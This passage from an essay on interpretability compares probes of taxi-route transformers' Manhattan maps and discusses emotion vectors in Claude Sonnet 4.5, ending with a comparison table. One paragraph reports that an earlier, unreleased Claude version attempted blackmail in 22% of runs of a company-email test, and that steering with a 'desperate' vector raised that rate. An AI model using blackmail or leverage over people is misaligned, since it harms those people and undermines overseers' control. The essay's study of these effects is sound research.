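| Training routes | Position correct, Vafa and colleagues' probe | Compression score, Vafa and colleagues | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy, Beckmann and colleagues | Streets recovered by a probe, Beckmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest with variation | 92% | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
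| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The models trained on shortest routes therefore still seem to have an incoherent map, even though they were very good at finding short routes. The ordinary probe scored above 90% on every model, so its results gave little sign of this incoherence. Its score is an average over positions in rides, so intersections that taxis often visit can dominate it. The probes also read different layers in different ways, which may explain some of the gap.

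Vafa and colleagues also found that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, solved all of their seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 for compression. The taxi results weaken such a score as evidence that a model has no coherent internal picture of the seats. Finding out whether it has one would require examining its internal states.

### What training can change

Random walks probably produce a better map because they reach each intersection from many sides and leave it in many directions, while shortest routes never include a wrong turn. This fits the theorem that general agents need an accurate model of their environment to succeed at many different goals.

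The training objective also matters. A transformer can look back at any earlier move, so ordinary training doesn't force it to summarise its situation in one internal state. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a second training task, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next move. They prove that if a transformer does both tasks perfectly, its states contain everything from the past that helps predict the future.

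On the random walks through Manhattan, the extra task raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under frequent random detours from 85% to 95%. The internal states also became simpler, with the equivalent of about 53 dimensions instead of 160. This inductive bias seems to have made the model more accurate. But training the model to predict several moves ahead instead also reached 95% with detours. Even ordinary training gave a higher compression score than the 0.50 that Vafa and colleagues measured, perhaps because Teoh and colleagues went through the data six times instead of once.

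A model can perform better without having a better internal map. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller random-walk model succeeded on 78% of rides with detours, compared with 63% for the large one, although their maps of Manhattan were about equally good. The smaller model confused intersections a third as often. Someone who compared only the routes might have concluded that its map was better.

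### What is a state for "desperate" about?

The taxi vectors influence behaviour and have an obvious standard of accuracy, since the taxi is either at a given intersection or not. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied states that have clear effects but no such obvious standard. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion or using a synonym. To get a vector for an emotion, they took the average activation over its stories and subtracted the average over the other stories. They also removed patterns common in neutral conversations.

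*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reviews these results and explains that related emotions have similar vectors, and that the main differences among the vectors roughly correspond to how pleasant and intense the emotions are. Adding the vectors to the model's activations changed its preferences and how often it misbehaved.

In the blackmail test with the company emails, the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Gurnee and colleagues studied never tried blackmail, but IT Brief Australia reports that an earlier, unreleased version did so 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. According to The Decoder, activity along the "desperate" direction also rises sharply without any intervention while the model is working out what to do.

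These results are good evidence that the state influences behaviour. They don't settle what it represents, because all of these would fit:

- the emotion of whichever character the text is about
- the kind of words that writers use for desperate characters
- the fact that the assistant has few options left
- some condition of the model itself
- an instruction to act as a desperate person would

The last of these would be a directive, which can't be true or false. The others could be accurate or inaccurate, but about different things. When the researchers add the vector, the emails stay the same. If the state represents how few options the assistant has, the edit makes it represent fewer than there are, yet blackmail becomes more common. The effect depends on how later layers use the state, whether or not it is accurate.

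A fire alarm is similar. Pressing the test button empties the building, which shows that the alarm controls what people do. To find out what the alarm detects, someone has to vary the smoke, heat and shower steam around it and see which sets it off.

Stories about emotions provide some evidence of this kind, but their vocabulary varies along with the emotion. Barenholtz tested static word vectors on similar stories about twelve emotions, which another language model had written under the same ban on naming the emotion. His method assigned 41–51% of new stories to the right emotion, compared with about 8% for random guessing. These weren't Sofroniew and colleagues' own stories, so we can't compare his results directly with Claude's. But the results do show that banning a word like "desperate" leaves plenty of related vocabulary in place, such as words about facing arrest or losing a job or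 a wife.

Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios that provide better evidence because they change one quantity and keep nearly all the words the same. For instance, two messages might differ only in whether the rent is due in thirty days or tomorrow. An average of word vectors would barely change, so a sharp rise in the "desperate" reading would have to depend on something more like the situation. Barenholtz agrees that his baseline can't account for such scenarios or for the effects of adding the vectors.

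The apparent content of a direction can also depend on how researchers construct it. In 2026, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg looked for a "pain" direction in 25 language models. Its cosine similarity with a fear direction was 0.12 when they subtracted the average of control sentences that included frightening ones, but 0.58 when they used only neutral sentences. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static vectors. Subtracting the frightening sentences removes some of the overlap with fear, so a low overlap is weak evidence that the direction represents pain in particular rather than distress in general.

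The most plausible interpretation of Claude's emotion vectors may be that they represent the emotion that suits whoever is speaking. The model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, and its representations for the current speaker overlap with the vectors from stories about other people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives a reason to expect this, which is that training pushes such models to act like a character with human-like traits. When Claude writes a reply, that character is the current speaker.

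On this reading, the state can be wrong, as it would be if "calm" were active for a story character who is plainly terrified, or for the assistant when its situation in the emails called for alarm. This doesn't tell us whether the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does. Anyone who interprets the state as a report of the model's own feelings needs a separate way to find out what the model feels before calling the report accurate, and there is no agreed way to do that.

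### The cases side by side

The table applies the criteria of information, use and possible error to the main cases, and adds whether each code is neutral.

| Case | Information | Use | Error | Neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Linear probes are right about 99.6% of squares | Editing a disc changes the predicted moves as expected | After an edit, the moves fit a board that is false of the game | No, discs are "mine" or "yours" |
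| Places and dates in Llama-2 | Probes explain about 90% of the variance in coordinates, but static vectors explain over half | Decoding doesn't test this | Half the places are over 750 km off, but the fault may be the probe's | Unclear, since much of the signal follows countries and centuries |
| Manhattan, random-walk model | Position is readable with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections | "Teleporting" the taxi changes its next move | On long, unusual rides, the wrong intersection can be most active and cause illegal turns | No, legal turns shape the map, and the compass depends on the goal |
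| Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The vectors apply across many contexts, though vocabulary may explain part of this | Adding them changes preferences and rates of blackmail | Checkable for characters in a text, but not for the model's own feelings | No, they depend on who is speaking |
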